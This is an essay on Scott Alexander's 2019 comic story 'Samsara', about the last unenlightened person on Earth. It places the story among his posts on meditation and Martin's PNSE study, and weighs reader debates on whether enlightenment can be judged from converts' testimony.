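# Scott Alexander's short story "Samsara"

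## What Alexander had written about enlightenment before November 2019

"Samsara" is a comic short story by Scott Alexander about the last unenlightened person in the world. Alexander, a psychiatrist, posted it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 4 November 2019. Two days later the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), which carries readings of his posts, released an audio version. The blog ran long essays on medicine, science and politics, along with book reviews and fiction. Many of its readers were rationalists, members of an online community around the blog and the forum LessWrong who were interested in clear reasoning, science and the future. In *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), Alexander called the blog a dojo where he and his commenters practised judging complicated cases a couple of times a week. Enlightenment was one of those cases. He had reviewed two meditation manuals by the end of 2018,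 and in October 2019 he published three posts on enlightenment in nine days.

Samsara, in Buddhism and Hinduism, is the cycle of birth, death and rebirth. More loosely, it means ordinary unenlightened life, with its craving and the suffering that craving causes. Enlightenment is the way out, a lasting change of mind that people seek through meditation. *Enlightenment AMA*, a post written with users of meditation apps in mind, describes it as a permanent cure for suffering. Enlightenment is also supposed to end the sense of being a separate self. The enlightened person still has a name, a job and preferences, but no longer feels like someone behind the eyes who has the thoughts and makes the decisions. In the Mahayana branch of Buddhism, which includes Zen and the Tibetan schools, a bodhisattva vows to work for the enlightenment of all beings. In many popular tellings, bodhisattvas also put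 off their own final release until everyone else has reached it, so taken literally, one unenlightened person would hold them all back.

### Bliss, manuals and a dating-site designer

Alexander had written comic fiction about perfect bliss in "Answer to Job", dated 15 March 2015 and reprinted in the anthology Slate Star Codex Abridged. Job asks God why he did not create a perfectly happy universe, and God replies that he did. Its inhabitants have no bodies or desires, and sit on lotus thrones contemplating the perfection of all things. (The same anthology includes an essay titled "Wirehead Gods On Lotus Thrones". A wirehead is someone who gets pleasure from direct stimulation of the brain.) God explains that if a person just is a certain computation, two minds filled entirely with bliss are the same mind, so a second copy of the perfect universe would add nobody. Once he had made every happy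 variation he could, he moved on to universes with some evil in them. In the story, ordinary life is less good than bliss but still worth adding if it holds more happiness than suffering, and Job points out that his own no longer does.

In *Book Review: Mastering The Core Teachings Of The Buddha* (18 September 2017), which covers the first of the two manuals, Alexander admits that he had always used the demands of a medical career as an excuse for not meditating. Daniel Ingram, who wrote the manual, undermined that excuse because he is an emergency physician who says he reached enlightenment just after medical school. Ingram's method, as Alexander summarizes it, is rather unmystical. The meditator builds up enough concentration to produce jhanas, states of deep absorption that can be intensely blissful. Instead of staying in them, the meditator uses that concentration to look at a wall or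 listen to the breeze closely enough to notice, for example, that a perception and the awareness of it are separate events.

*Gupta On Enlightenment* took up the question of whether such accounts deserve belief. The post quotes the Ingram review, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) carried a reading of it on 21 April 2018, so Alexander wrote it at some point in the seven months between. Vinay Gupta, the designer of a blockchain-based dating site, says that he meditated for an hour or so a day for six years and then, the morning after a drug trip, pictured an amplifier and saw his own hand turn it off. His internal monologue stopped and never came back. For a couple of weeks he thought he had gone mad, though he could still work and cook, and nobody around him noticed much. Getting enlightened, by his estimate, takes about as much work as a PhD. (In the story it takes a weekend.)

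Gupta's description matched Ingram's at many points. Alexander at first took this for a good sign, then mostly talked himself out of it. Gupta himself holds that people come back from the experience with whatever mythology their culture had given them. Two Christian saints might describe the same vision in the same words, and other Christians would agree. Alexander asked why it should count for more when two scientifically minded, religiously tolerant men report that it is all science and that all religions are one.

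His tentative answer drew on a theory that the brain is a predictor, combining incoming data with prior expectations. Vision supplies so much data that expectations rarely override it, while pain supplies little, which is why placebos work on it. Enlightenment might supply so little data, or data so alien, that people see what they have learned to expect. On this view, something happens in the brain, but what enlightened people then say about the universe is poor evidence of what it is like.

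The post ends with Alexander's account of patients who took up meditation to relieve stress and had mystical experiences that nobody had warned them about. He treats the symptoms and forbids further meditation, and most of them go back to their regular lives, which in Buddhist terms means returning to samsara. He supposes that if there is an afterlife, some cosmic wisdom deity will be very angry with him.

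### What ordinary consciousness might be good for

The second manual was *The Mind Illuminated*, which Alexander reviewed in 2018. Its author, the Buddhist teacher Culadasa, said that a reader who followed his instructions could be enlightened within a few years. In September 2019 Culadasa's community accused him of cheating on his wife with prostitutes for many years. Alexander responded on 16 October with *Is Enlightenment Compatible With Sex Scandals?* (2019), noting that Culadasa disputed details but did not seem to deny that something of the kind had happened.

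Alexander's argument starts with the number of public sex scandals among prominent Buddhist teachers. Three of the four great founders of American Zen had caused one, by a count he took from *The Atlantic*, and the fourth had a successor who did. The two most famous teachers of Tibetan Buddhism in the United States had scandals as well. These men were among the most accomplished practitioners alive, many with official certification, and if none of them was really enlightened, Alexander saw little reason to think that anybody can be. Few modern teachers promise moral perfection, but some promise freedom from craving, and repeated adultery suggests at least as much desire as anyone else has. He suggested that Buddhists might retreat to the minimal claim that enlightenment changes how the brain processes suffering and selfhood but does not lead to better decisions.

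Alexander went through the usual excuses and found that none applied to Culadasa. Culadasa was an American, so there was no clash between a patriarchal Asian upbringing and the liberal West. He had not slept with his students. Most of his training was in the Theravada tradition, which lacks the Mahayana emphasis on enlightened people transcending ordinary norms. A practitioner who claimed to be enlightened offered Alexander another explanation, that meditation dissolves social conditioning. An inner compassion is then supposed to emerge, but sometimes it doesn't, and a person with neither conditioning nor compassion does well enough in a monastery but badly among temptations.

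Alexander then raised, but did not answer, the question that bears most directly on the story: "Are there advantages to samsara?" Algernon's Law, a rationalist maxim named after Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, holds that a simple improvement to the human mind with no drawbacks probably does not exist, because natural selection would already have produced it. Changing the brain's usual state takes powerful drugs or years of practice, so that state presumably does something useful. He asked whether its advantages might be connected with the scandals. He also wondered whether meditation loosens the brain's prior expectations, as LSD may, and whether the ways enlightened people go wrong could therefore be a clue to what strong expectations are for.

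The argument is incomplete because natural selection favours contentment only where it helps reproduction. A state of mind could have no drawback that a person cares about and still have been selected against because serene people raised fewer children. Algernon's Law therefore gives some reason to expect a reproductive disadvantage, but the claim that such a state harms the person or their spouse needs separate evidence.

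The scandals are that evidence, and readers disputed it in the comments. kaakitwitaasota pointed out that nobody had a base rate. martinw answered that the scandals covered more than half of the top names in a small field, and that one certified master who cheats on his wife is enough to refute a claim that enlightenment ends worldly desire. That is right, but showing that enlightenment makes conduct *worse* would require comparing these teachers with equally famous and admired men who never meditated. A third reader, igor47, also suspected that enlightened people who write books and seek fame are unusual among the enlightened. RomeoStevens disputed the premise that enlightenment ends desire. He wrote that meditation removes craving, the sense that one *should* get what one desires, but that the desire itself can stay. He guessed that Culadasa was not suffering at all.

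### The PNSE paper

Five days later, on 21 October, Alexander published *The PNSE Paper* (2019), an account of a study by Jeffery Martin, who practises Reiki (a form of healing by laying on hands) and runs a Center for the Study of Non-Symbolic Consciousness. Alexander warned that Martin was not the most sober of sceptics. PNSE stands for persistent non-symbolic experience, a religiously neutral term for the state that people who call themselves enlightened describe. Martin chose the term because potential subjects would accept it, and he counted an experience as persistent if it had lasted at least a year.

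Alexander was reading an early version, in which Martin said he had found 1,200 willing people and drew mainly on in-depth interviews with the first 50. The journal version, *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences* (Martin, 2020), reports on a larger group of 319. To qualify, people had to say they were in such a state and belong to a community that backed the claim. Martin found the first participants through books and public documents, then asked them to suggest others. Their average age was 54, 78 per cent were men, and 72 per cent lived in the United States. About 14 per cent had never meditated or practised contemplative prayer. Martin met each participant in person, usually at home, and most interviews lasted six to twelve hours. He began with up to an hour of casual talk, partly to pick up the person's vocabulary, and then asked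 about thoughts, emotions, perception, memory and the sense of self, returning to the same questions in different forms.

He sorted the answers into "locations" along a line leading away from normal consciousness. About 95 per cent of his subjects fell within the first four.

- **Location 1.** The self feels larger than the body, the mind is quieter, and there is a background sense that things are fundamentally okay. A man whom another driver cuts off may still swear and make a rude gesture, but he is calm again within seconds.
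- **Location 2.** The central observer disappears. Subjects spoke of seeing without a seer.
- **Location 3.** A single, almost constant emotion remains, a mixture of compassion, joy and love, with a feeling of union with God or with an all-pervasive consciousness.
- **Location 4.** Emotion goes too, along with all thoughts about oneself and any sense of making decisions. People who had arrived from an earlier location nevertheless rated their well-being as higher.

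Alexander liked the places where this inner story differed from what other people could see. Subjects prepared to explain their transformation at work, then drove home puzzled that nobody had noticed it. They kept their politics, hobbies and taste in clothes. People at the far end said that they could not decide or do anything, but they included a doctoral student, a young professor with a promising career and an executive who sat on various boards. Many believed that they had trouble recalling their own past, yet talked about it as fully as anyone else. Their trouble with appointments seemed real, since Martin found lists stuck to televisions and doors and beside toilets in their homes. This is the closest the study comes to the kind of drawback Algernon's Law predicts, and it is modest; the subjects said they would rather keep the lists than go back.

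In the best-known case, a subject lost his father and then his sister within a week, while one of his children was in serious trouble. Over dinner he told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful. At the bar, his girlfriend told a colleague of Martin's that he was sleeping badly, had lost his appetite and was much tenser than usual. The subject was a retired doctor, trained to recognize these signs of stress. Martin made only three such follow-up visits, each because the subject's life looked unusually hard, and found the same mismatch every time. Nobody checked the other 316 subjects, so the result should be read as three out of three among people under severe strain, not three out of 319.

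The version Alexander quoted includes two examples that are missing from the 2020 article. During private yoga sessions, subjects insisted that their muscles were relaxed while the instructor could feel the tension with her hand. Several white men who said they could no longer be racist or sexist took Harvard's online implicit-bias tests, and the tests showed some bias in all of them. The second example is weak. A commenter, Nornagest, replied that the test might be at fault, and even Enkidum, who defended such research as replicable, thought it badly wrong to treat a score as proof of racism or sexism.

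Alexander thought the subjects could be telling the truth. He compared them to patients who are constantly miserable and sure that everyone can see it, yet speak fluently, dress well and hold down stressful jobs. He reasoned that extreme peace could be just as invisible to others. He wrote that the study gave a basis for a minimal account of enlightenment like Ingram's, in which it is a different kind of internal experience that does not bring better willpower, much self-understanding or supernatural powers. He found this about as surprising as the discovery of a new mental disorder, which he would believe in if 50 people with no history of lying reported having it.

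That is reasonable for the claim that something has changed in how these people experience their lives, but for very little else, because of how Martin chose them. He had no comparison group and had not measured anyone before the change. Subjects recommended other subjects, and their communities had already approved their stories, so Alexander's own worry about the two saints applies here too. Martin maintains that no subject could have known another's answers in advance, but he also writes that he often put subjects in touch with one another. He left out 17 people who said that they had once had the experience and lost it, nine of whom lost it during a period of extreme stress. This excluded the people best placed to say that the peace can end.

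Martin's own figures show how much the selection could matter. About 70 per cent of the interviewees said that their change had come in an instant, but when he later tried to induce the change in volunteers with a four-month programme of meditation and positive psychology, about 70 per cent of those who changed did so gradually.

The subjects' enthusiasm is also hard to use as evidence. Almost none of them wanted to go back, but they tended to regard their current location as the ideal one wherever they were, sometimes even after moving backwards. Many denied that people at other locations were enlightened at all. A well-known Buddhist teacher was so sure that a man at Location 4 was just stuck in a jhana that he entered the jhana himself, mid-interview, so that Martin could compare the two. He later changed his mind, and eventually reached Location 4. This certainty seems to come with whichever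 state a person is in, so someone outside that state has little reason to be persuaded by it.

Alexander published a post of readers' replies on 24 October. It opens with a reader called Alex M, who complains of "fuzzy thinking and lack of falsifiable empirical testing" among rationalists (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). This is a fair objection to most of what Martin collected for the study, since no observation could contradict a man who says he has no self. It is less fair to the dinner and the yoga sessions, where subjects made claims about their own bodies that someone else could check, and got them wrong.

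Another commenter on the original post returned to the evolutionary puzzle. This reader thought something must be lost in PNSE, perhaps the ability to cope outside a familiar routine, because it would be a cruel trick of evolution to make people suffer if they could function equally well without suffering. The commenter also asked whether, if nearly everybody already lived in PNSE and one person dropped out of it, that person would feel enlightened compared with the rest. "Samsara", which has one unenlightened narrator in an enlightened world, appeared eleven days after the follow-up post.

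## The story, November 2019

"Samsara" opens with a man in a golden robe at the narrator's front door, holding a clipboard. The narrator treats him like a canvasser and says, "Not interested." The man, an acolyte, says please. Before the narrator can refuse again, the acolyte pushes a wad of $100 bills into the narrator's hand and asks for a few moments of attention. The first joke is that he hands out money, since people who come to the door for a cause usually ask for it.

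He gets his few moments only because the narrator is too astonished to move. The narrator thinks these people surely can't afford to do this for everybody. "There is no everybody," the acolyte replies, because the narrator is the last unenlightened person in the world.

The narrator decides that this "sort of made sense" and explains why. Twenty years earlier, some seekers in San Francisco had stripped the ancient techniques down to their essentials and optimized them. They produced a weekend retreat of drugs, meditation and ecstatic dance that enlightens everyone who attends. Their organization, the Order Of The Golden Lotus, spread through California and then the rest of the world.

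This account covers only the story's opening paragraphs. The essay *The Mysticism of Scott Alexander* summarizes the whole plot: the last unenlightened person on Earth "desperately tries to remain unenlightened".

Much of the opening's comedy comes from describing a religion as if it were a technology company. The founders are "hippie/yuppie/techie" seekers and the Order is a "cult/movement/startup". The narrator doesn't choose between these words or give the reader any basis for choosing. The narrator also reports a 100 per cent success rate as fact, though it sounds like a line from an investor pitch. The Order spreads like wildfire, and the narrator takes the dead metaphor literally by adding that wildfires spread even faster than usual in California.

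Soon investment bankers and soccer moms are telling their book clubs that they have "grasped the peace beyond understanding" and vanquished their ego-selves. The first boast contradicts itself, since to grasp something is to understand it. "Grasping" is also a common English word for the clinging that, in Buddhist teaching, keeps people in samsara. The second boast contradicts itself too, because taking credit for vanquishing the ego requires an ego.

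In his next sentence, the acolyte explains "There is no everybody" in commercial terms, saying that there are no other customers left. The line can also be read as a Buddhist remark about the self, though nothing in the scene requires that reading. A talk published by Everyday Zen quotes a Buddhist text in which Subhuti, a disciple of the Buddha, teaches that "beings have no real existence". The speaker explains this as emptiness, the idea that neither people nor anything else has a fixed existence of its own. If the acolyte means the line that way, he undercuts his own errand, because he has just paid cash to talk to the last person, who would not exist either.

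### What the last holdout is worth

The narrator's objection about cost fails because the Order can spend more on each unconverted person as fewer remain. With an invented budget of $1 billion, it could spend $1 each on a billion people, $1,000 each on a million, or the whole amount on one. The narrator objects as if a billion people remained, but the acolyte is trying to convert the last one.

This explains how the Order can afford the bribe, but not why it would want to. A company would normally give up on its last reluctant customer, because one more sale brings in no more than any other. But a group that wants to end suffering, and believes that only one person still suffers, has nothing better to spend the money on. The Order would have a stronger motive if it needed *everyone*, as a developer may need every house on a block and so have to pay whatever the last owner asks. In the popular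 version of the bodhisattva vow, one holdout delays all the bodhisattvas in the same way. The acolyte does not mention the vow in the opening, though, and he may just be repeating what worked on several billion other people.

Holdouts also have a financial reason to refuse. The sum available for each one rises with every conversion, and the Order has no reason to keep paying once the last one gives in. If the money tempted the narrator, it would do so through the craving that the retreat is supposed to remove, but on the doorstep it works by surprise instead.

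### Selling without an ego

The acolyte has presumably been through the retreat himself, since the narrator is the only unenlightened person left, but he behaves much like any other salesman. He keeps going after the narrator refuses, and puts the money in the narrator's hand before hearing another refusal. The earlier converts haven't changed much outwardly. They still go to book clubs, though they now have something new to talk about there. This fits the PNSE interviews, whose subjects' friends and families had often noticed no change. It also fits the minimal account of enlightenment that Alexander had drawn from those interviews two weeks earlier.

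The acolyte's pushiness doesn't prove that he still has an ego. Someone free of craving might knock on doors out of compassion, and be just as pushy if the alternative were leaving a person to suffer. The talk at the book clubs is slightly stronger evidence of ego, since it sounds like showing off, but it could also be recruitment, which would fit the Order's rapid spread.

### Not interested

The narrator's refusal begins as an ordinary brush-off, the kind many people give to someone with a clipboard. The narrator says "Not interested" before the acolyte has spoken, and only afterwards learns that nobody else is still refusing. The opening doesn't explain why the narrator has stayed away for twenty years, but it rules out some obvious reasons. The retreat takes a weekend, so the narrator can hardly claim to lack time, as Alexander once did, citing his medical career. An organization that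 hands out $100 bills on doorsteps would presumably waive the fee. The narrator also doesn't doubt that the method works.

This last concession separates the story from another of Alexander's, "Universal Love, Said the Cactus Person". As *The Mysticism of Scott Alexander* retells it, a researcher takes the psychedelic brew ayahuasca and meets a cactus person and a big green bat. To test whether they are real, he asks them to factor a very large number, which would show that they know something no human does. They talk about universal love and transcendent joy instead. The bat gives a fairly insightful speech about enlightenment, using a metaphor about cars, but neither of them will factor the number. The researcher can reasonably hold out for proof, but the narrator of "Samsara" has already conceded what proof would settle, so he would need another reason for a considered refusal, such as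 an objection to how the Order recruits or a belief that ordinary consciousness is worth keeping. The second reason would answer the question Alexander had asked in October, whether samsara has advantages.

The opening doesn't show what those advantages might be. It does show that, by holding out, the narrator stands to lose the peace that everyone else on Earth now has and any hope of being left alone by the Order. If the one-line summary is right that the narrator goes on to resist *desperately*, the plot has a further joke, because a desperate wish to stay unenlightened is itself a craving.

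## What readers have made of it, 2019 to 2026

Written responses to "Samsara" are hard to find outside the blog where it appeared. *The Mysticism of Scott Alexander* mentions the story in a single line, as part of a list of fiction that the essay treats as a clue to Alexander's attitude to mysticism. An online bibliography on meditation also lists it, alongside studies of meditation's benefits and adverse effects, but neither source discusses the story's ending.

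The essay's general theory of Alexander's fiction is that he argues for reason almost without reservation in his non-fiction but admits in his stories, perhaps unconsciously, that rationalism has limits. The main evidence is Uriel, a well-meaning angel in his novel *Unsong* who runs the universe as a buggy piece of software and has killed people for using too many system resources. The theory fits *Unsong* better than "Samsara", because in "Samsara" the mystics did the optimizing.

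### Several billion satisfied customers

The story's premise raises the question of whether a person should accept a change of mind that everyone who has been through it recommends. Readers can argue about this without knowing how the plot turns out.

The case for accepting is that the converts, unlike the holdout, have lived in both states. John Stuart Mill used a similar test in *Utilitarianism*, where he compared two pleasures by asking which one people who know both prefer. That test favors the Order, because the several billion converts prefer their new state and the narrator isn't qualified to compare the two.

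Converts can't do much more than recommend, though. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a person whose friends have all become vampires. They love it and say nobody can understand what it is like without becoming one. That person can't choose by picturing the result, which is how people usually make big decisions. Alexander included a version of this problem in a later story, "Idol Words", where an idol who isn't allowed to give knowledge directly tells a petitioner, "I can only tell you that there is something worth knowing."

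In *G Gordon Worley III's Shortform*, a set of notes on LessWrong, Worley says that Buddhist philosophy values gnosis most, meaning direct knowledge that words can only point at, followed by practical skill, opinion and reasoned knowledge, in that order. The story's narrator has only other people's word about enlightenment, which ranks low, and the obvious way for him to gain gnosis is to go on the retreat.

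The retreat may also change the standard by which people judge it. A drug whose only effect was to make people glad they had taken it would get perfect reviews. Suppose everyone would approve of the retreat whether it really improved their lives or merely produced approval. The reviews would then have probability 1 under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the reviews would not be evidence for one over the other. They would still be evidence against another possibility, that the retreat makes people miserable and leaves them able to say so.

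Extra converts wouldn't make their testimony more believable, because if they were wrong, they would all be wrong in the same way. A few dissatisfied customers would make the others more believable by showing that a person can come out of the retreat and still dislike it.

*The Mysticism of Scott Alexander* quotes the cognitive scientist Marvin Minsky on how such approval might arise. Minsky suggested that a mind under severe stress can short-circuit its own reasoning and become convinced that some unsolvable problem, such as the purpose of existence, has a complete explanation, which the person can't quite remember afterwards. This would explain why some converts are certain about the universe, but not why some are happier. Alexander asked in a post on mysticism and pattern-matching why people who have mystical experiences become better adjusted.

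A defender of the converts can reply that the holdout's standard isn't neutral either. It came from natural selection, upbringing and a lifetime of being unenlightened, and someone who has never been without a self will naturally value having one. The objection would also count against education. People who have learned to enjoy difficult music judge their lessons by tastes the lessons gave them, but nobody concludes that they shouldn't have taken the lessons.

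The first half of this reply seems right, so suspicion of the converts isn't enough to show that the holdout is right. The comparison with education is weaker. A child who can't read can still see that an older sister finds the right bus by looking at the sign, so the child can judge school partly by standards that school didn't supply. For the comparison to hold, enlightenment would need a similar benefit that unenlightened people could recognise.

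### The same argument about real meditation

Rationalists have argued about much of this in *Enlightenment AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on LessWrong that was online by August 2025. The thread is about real meditation and is not a response to "Samsara", but its host, lsusr, is roughly in the acolyte's position, and several questioners are in the narrator's. lsusr claims to have had perhaps five to eight awakenings, depending on how one counts, with the latest less than two months before the comment that mentions it.

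Some readers looked for evidence that an outsider could check. One asked whether lsusr's executive function had improved, and how well lsusr's everyday behaviour now matched carefully considered values. Another compared Buddhist promises to an onion, complaining that magical powers turn out to be a metaphor for productivity, which turns out to be a metaphor for a kind of happiness that is difficult to describe. Each reinterpretation leaves an outsider with less to check.

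lsusr's own claim shrinks as well. In a footnote, the opening post's permanent cure becomes a reduction of one or more orders of magnitude, and in the replies it is "perhaps an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. One reader wanted to know whether this referred to frequency, duration or intensity, and what the units were. lsusr answered that it was all of them, and gave no units. Taken literally, a tenfold cut in each would be a thousandfold cut in the total, so the number probably just means "a lot".

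The zero point of the scale is a further problem. lsusr says mystics measure suffering on an absolute scale, while other people use one that only feels absolute, much as 0°C is cold but not the absence of heat. Suppose a man rates his suffering at 2, and on awakening discovers another 98 points he had never noticed. A tenfold reduction takes him from 100 to 10, and he would have denied having at least 88 of the 90 points he lost.

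That may still be a real benefit. lsusr, who had always found socks uncomfortable, discovered a seamless kind made for diabetics and then found that the same soft fabric came in shirts and underwear. People do put up with discomforts that they notice only once the discomfort stops. But one reader, borrowing another's summary, set out the difficulty in *Enlightenment AMA* as a timeline: a person says "I'm fine", meditates, and then says it was actually torment. The suffering may have been there all along without reaching verbal thought, or there may have been none until meditation changed the person's perception so that the same things now hurt. The reader asked what evidence, visible to somebody else, favoured the first explanation.

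Some such evidence could exist. lsusr remembers having always been happy, "but in a tense way", and tension can show in a person's muscles and sleep. A record of that tension from before the meditation would support the first explanation, but a later memory of it provides little support because a changed perception could produce the same memory. lsusr also admits to having taken up meditation, as many people do, after hitting rock bottom. This is hard to reconcile with having always been happy, but it suggests that some of the suffering was apparent at the time.

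A commenter on *The Mysticism of Scott Alexander* gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. The commenter estimates that meditation cut their stress by 80 to 90 per cent, and they wouldn't give it up. But they gradually became more sensitive to the stress that remained, until it felt like far more than 10 or 20 per cent. If meditation can make the same amount of stress feel greater, meditators may overestimate how bad their lives were before they started.

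### Refusing without doubting the converts

One reader of *Enlightenment AMA* had a reason to refuse enlightenment that didn't depend on any of this. The reader reported hardly suffering at all, and quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who says he literally doesn't have unhappy days. lsusr had warned that pleasure dissolves along with discomfort, at least for some definition of pleasure, and the reader didn't want to give up pleasure to get rid of so little suffering. This is a stronger position than distrust, because the reader accepts the convert's description and still declines.

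lsusr had already answered a similar worry with a comparison. After throwing away most of their belongings, lsusr found that the new room at its messiest had less clutter than the old room at its tidiest. Pleasure, on this account, is like the relief of having just tidied up, and a person who can't make much of a mess doesn't need it. The comparison works only if clutter is all that matters about a room. Someone who was fond of the belongings has lost something that it doesn't count.

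The same assumption appears in lsusr's remark that suffering is like heat, a real quantity, while its opposite is like cold, which is only the absence of heat. If that were the whole truth about value, the best possible life would be no better than no life. Another reader asked lsusr whether a world with conscious beings could ever be better than an empty one. lsusr says that experience without judgement remains after awakening, such as biting into an apple for the first time. That sounds pleasant, but it is an odd thing to recommend if pleasantness doesn't count towards value.

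Readers also argued about the word "suffering". One reader rejected a definition of it as the feeling that the world ought to be different. Someone who believes that everyone should be equal before the law has a view about how the world ought to be, the reader pointed out, but nobody would ordinarily call that view suffering. The distinction matters to a holdout, who might be glad to lose the pain of a headache but want to keep any dissatisfaction that leads to reform.

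lsusr's answer to worries of this kind is that awakening removes desire and leaves motivation. A doctor who has treated countless cancer patients works hard for each of them, but is long past suffering when one dies. The example shows that the two can come apart. Getting there took lsusr a while, however. At stream entry, the traditional name for a first awakening, most of lsusr's desire disappeared, and for several months the habits that had depended on it slowly ran down. (The Order's customers presumably have to be back at work on Monday.)

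### Harms, and people who came back

lsusr has had two psychotic episodes, with delusions but no hallucinations, and blames them on a combination of meditation, lost sleep and "psychomagic". Both sped up the meditative progress, but lsusr says that this wasn't worth the damage they did to daily life. This is the kind of partial complaint that makes a witness more credible, since it shows that awakening hasn't made lsusr approve of everything connected with it. It also shows that the real method is riskier than a weekend with a 100 per cent success rate.

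Other readers raised the evolutionary puzzle too, asking how lsusr could be sure of not needing the information that suffering provides. lsusr replied that the sensory signals still arrive, as something like vibrations, and that a meditator still acts to protect the body. lsusr added that a meditator can go through a vulnerable period, as after surgery, before ending up healthier. Another commenter proposed that suffering signals something like a prediction error, and that meditation reduces suffering by correcting these errors.

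Claiming that meditation ends distress is different from claiming that it stops people from noticing their distress. If meditation corrects errors, the body should calm down along with the mind. The bereaved doctor in Martin's PNSE study is therefore hard to explain under this theory, because the doctor seems to have stopped noticing distress that was still there.

Outward calm is also poor evidence of awakening. lsusr describes a woman with severe arthritis in her hands who barely mentions it and never shows hurt or tension, as an example of the small signs that reveal an awakened person. But many people who have never meditated bear pain the same way. And awakening would not guarantee that someone who recommends it has good intentions. lsusr can easily imagine an awakened cult leader who brainwashes people.

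A holdout who is tired of testimony might try enlightenment and see. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, encountered the limits of such tests when discussing whether the blissful jhanas are better than sex. One thought "better than sex" meant very little, because sex ranges from the regrettable to the spiritual. The commenter suggested asking people whether they would rather lose the ability to have sex or to enter jhanas, but added that there was unfortunately no way to run the experiment. Enlightenment is even harder to test this way. lsusr describes it as a trait that needs no upkeep, like believing in gravity, so someone who tries it for a weekend may have only the new state to judge it from, whereas a meditator can look back on a jhana from an ordinary state of mind.

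The most useful witnesses would be people who had been enlightened and then stopped. Daniel Ingram, the emergency physician whose manual Alexander reviewed, was one of them, at least briefly. According to lsusr, he reported that he lost his insights during a severe illness and began suffering again. That counts in favour of enlightenment, though someone that ill might have been suffering anyway. The 17 people whom Martin excluded because they had lost PNSE were unenlightened again, like the narrator, and could have said whether they wanted it back.
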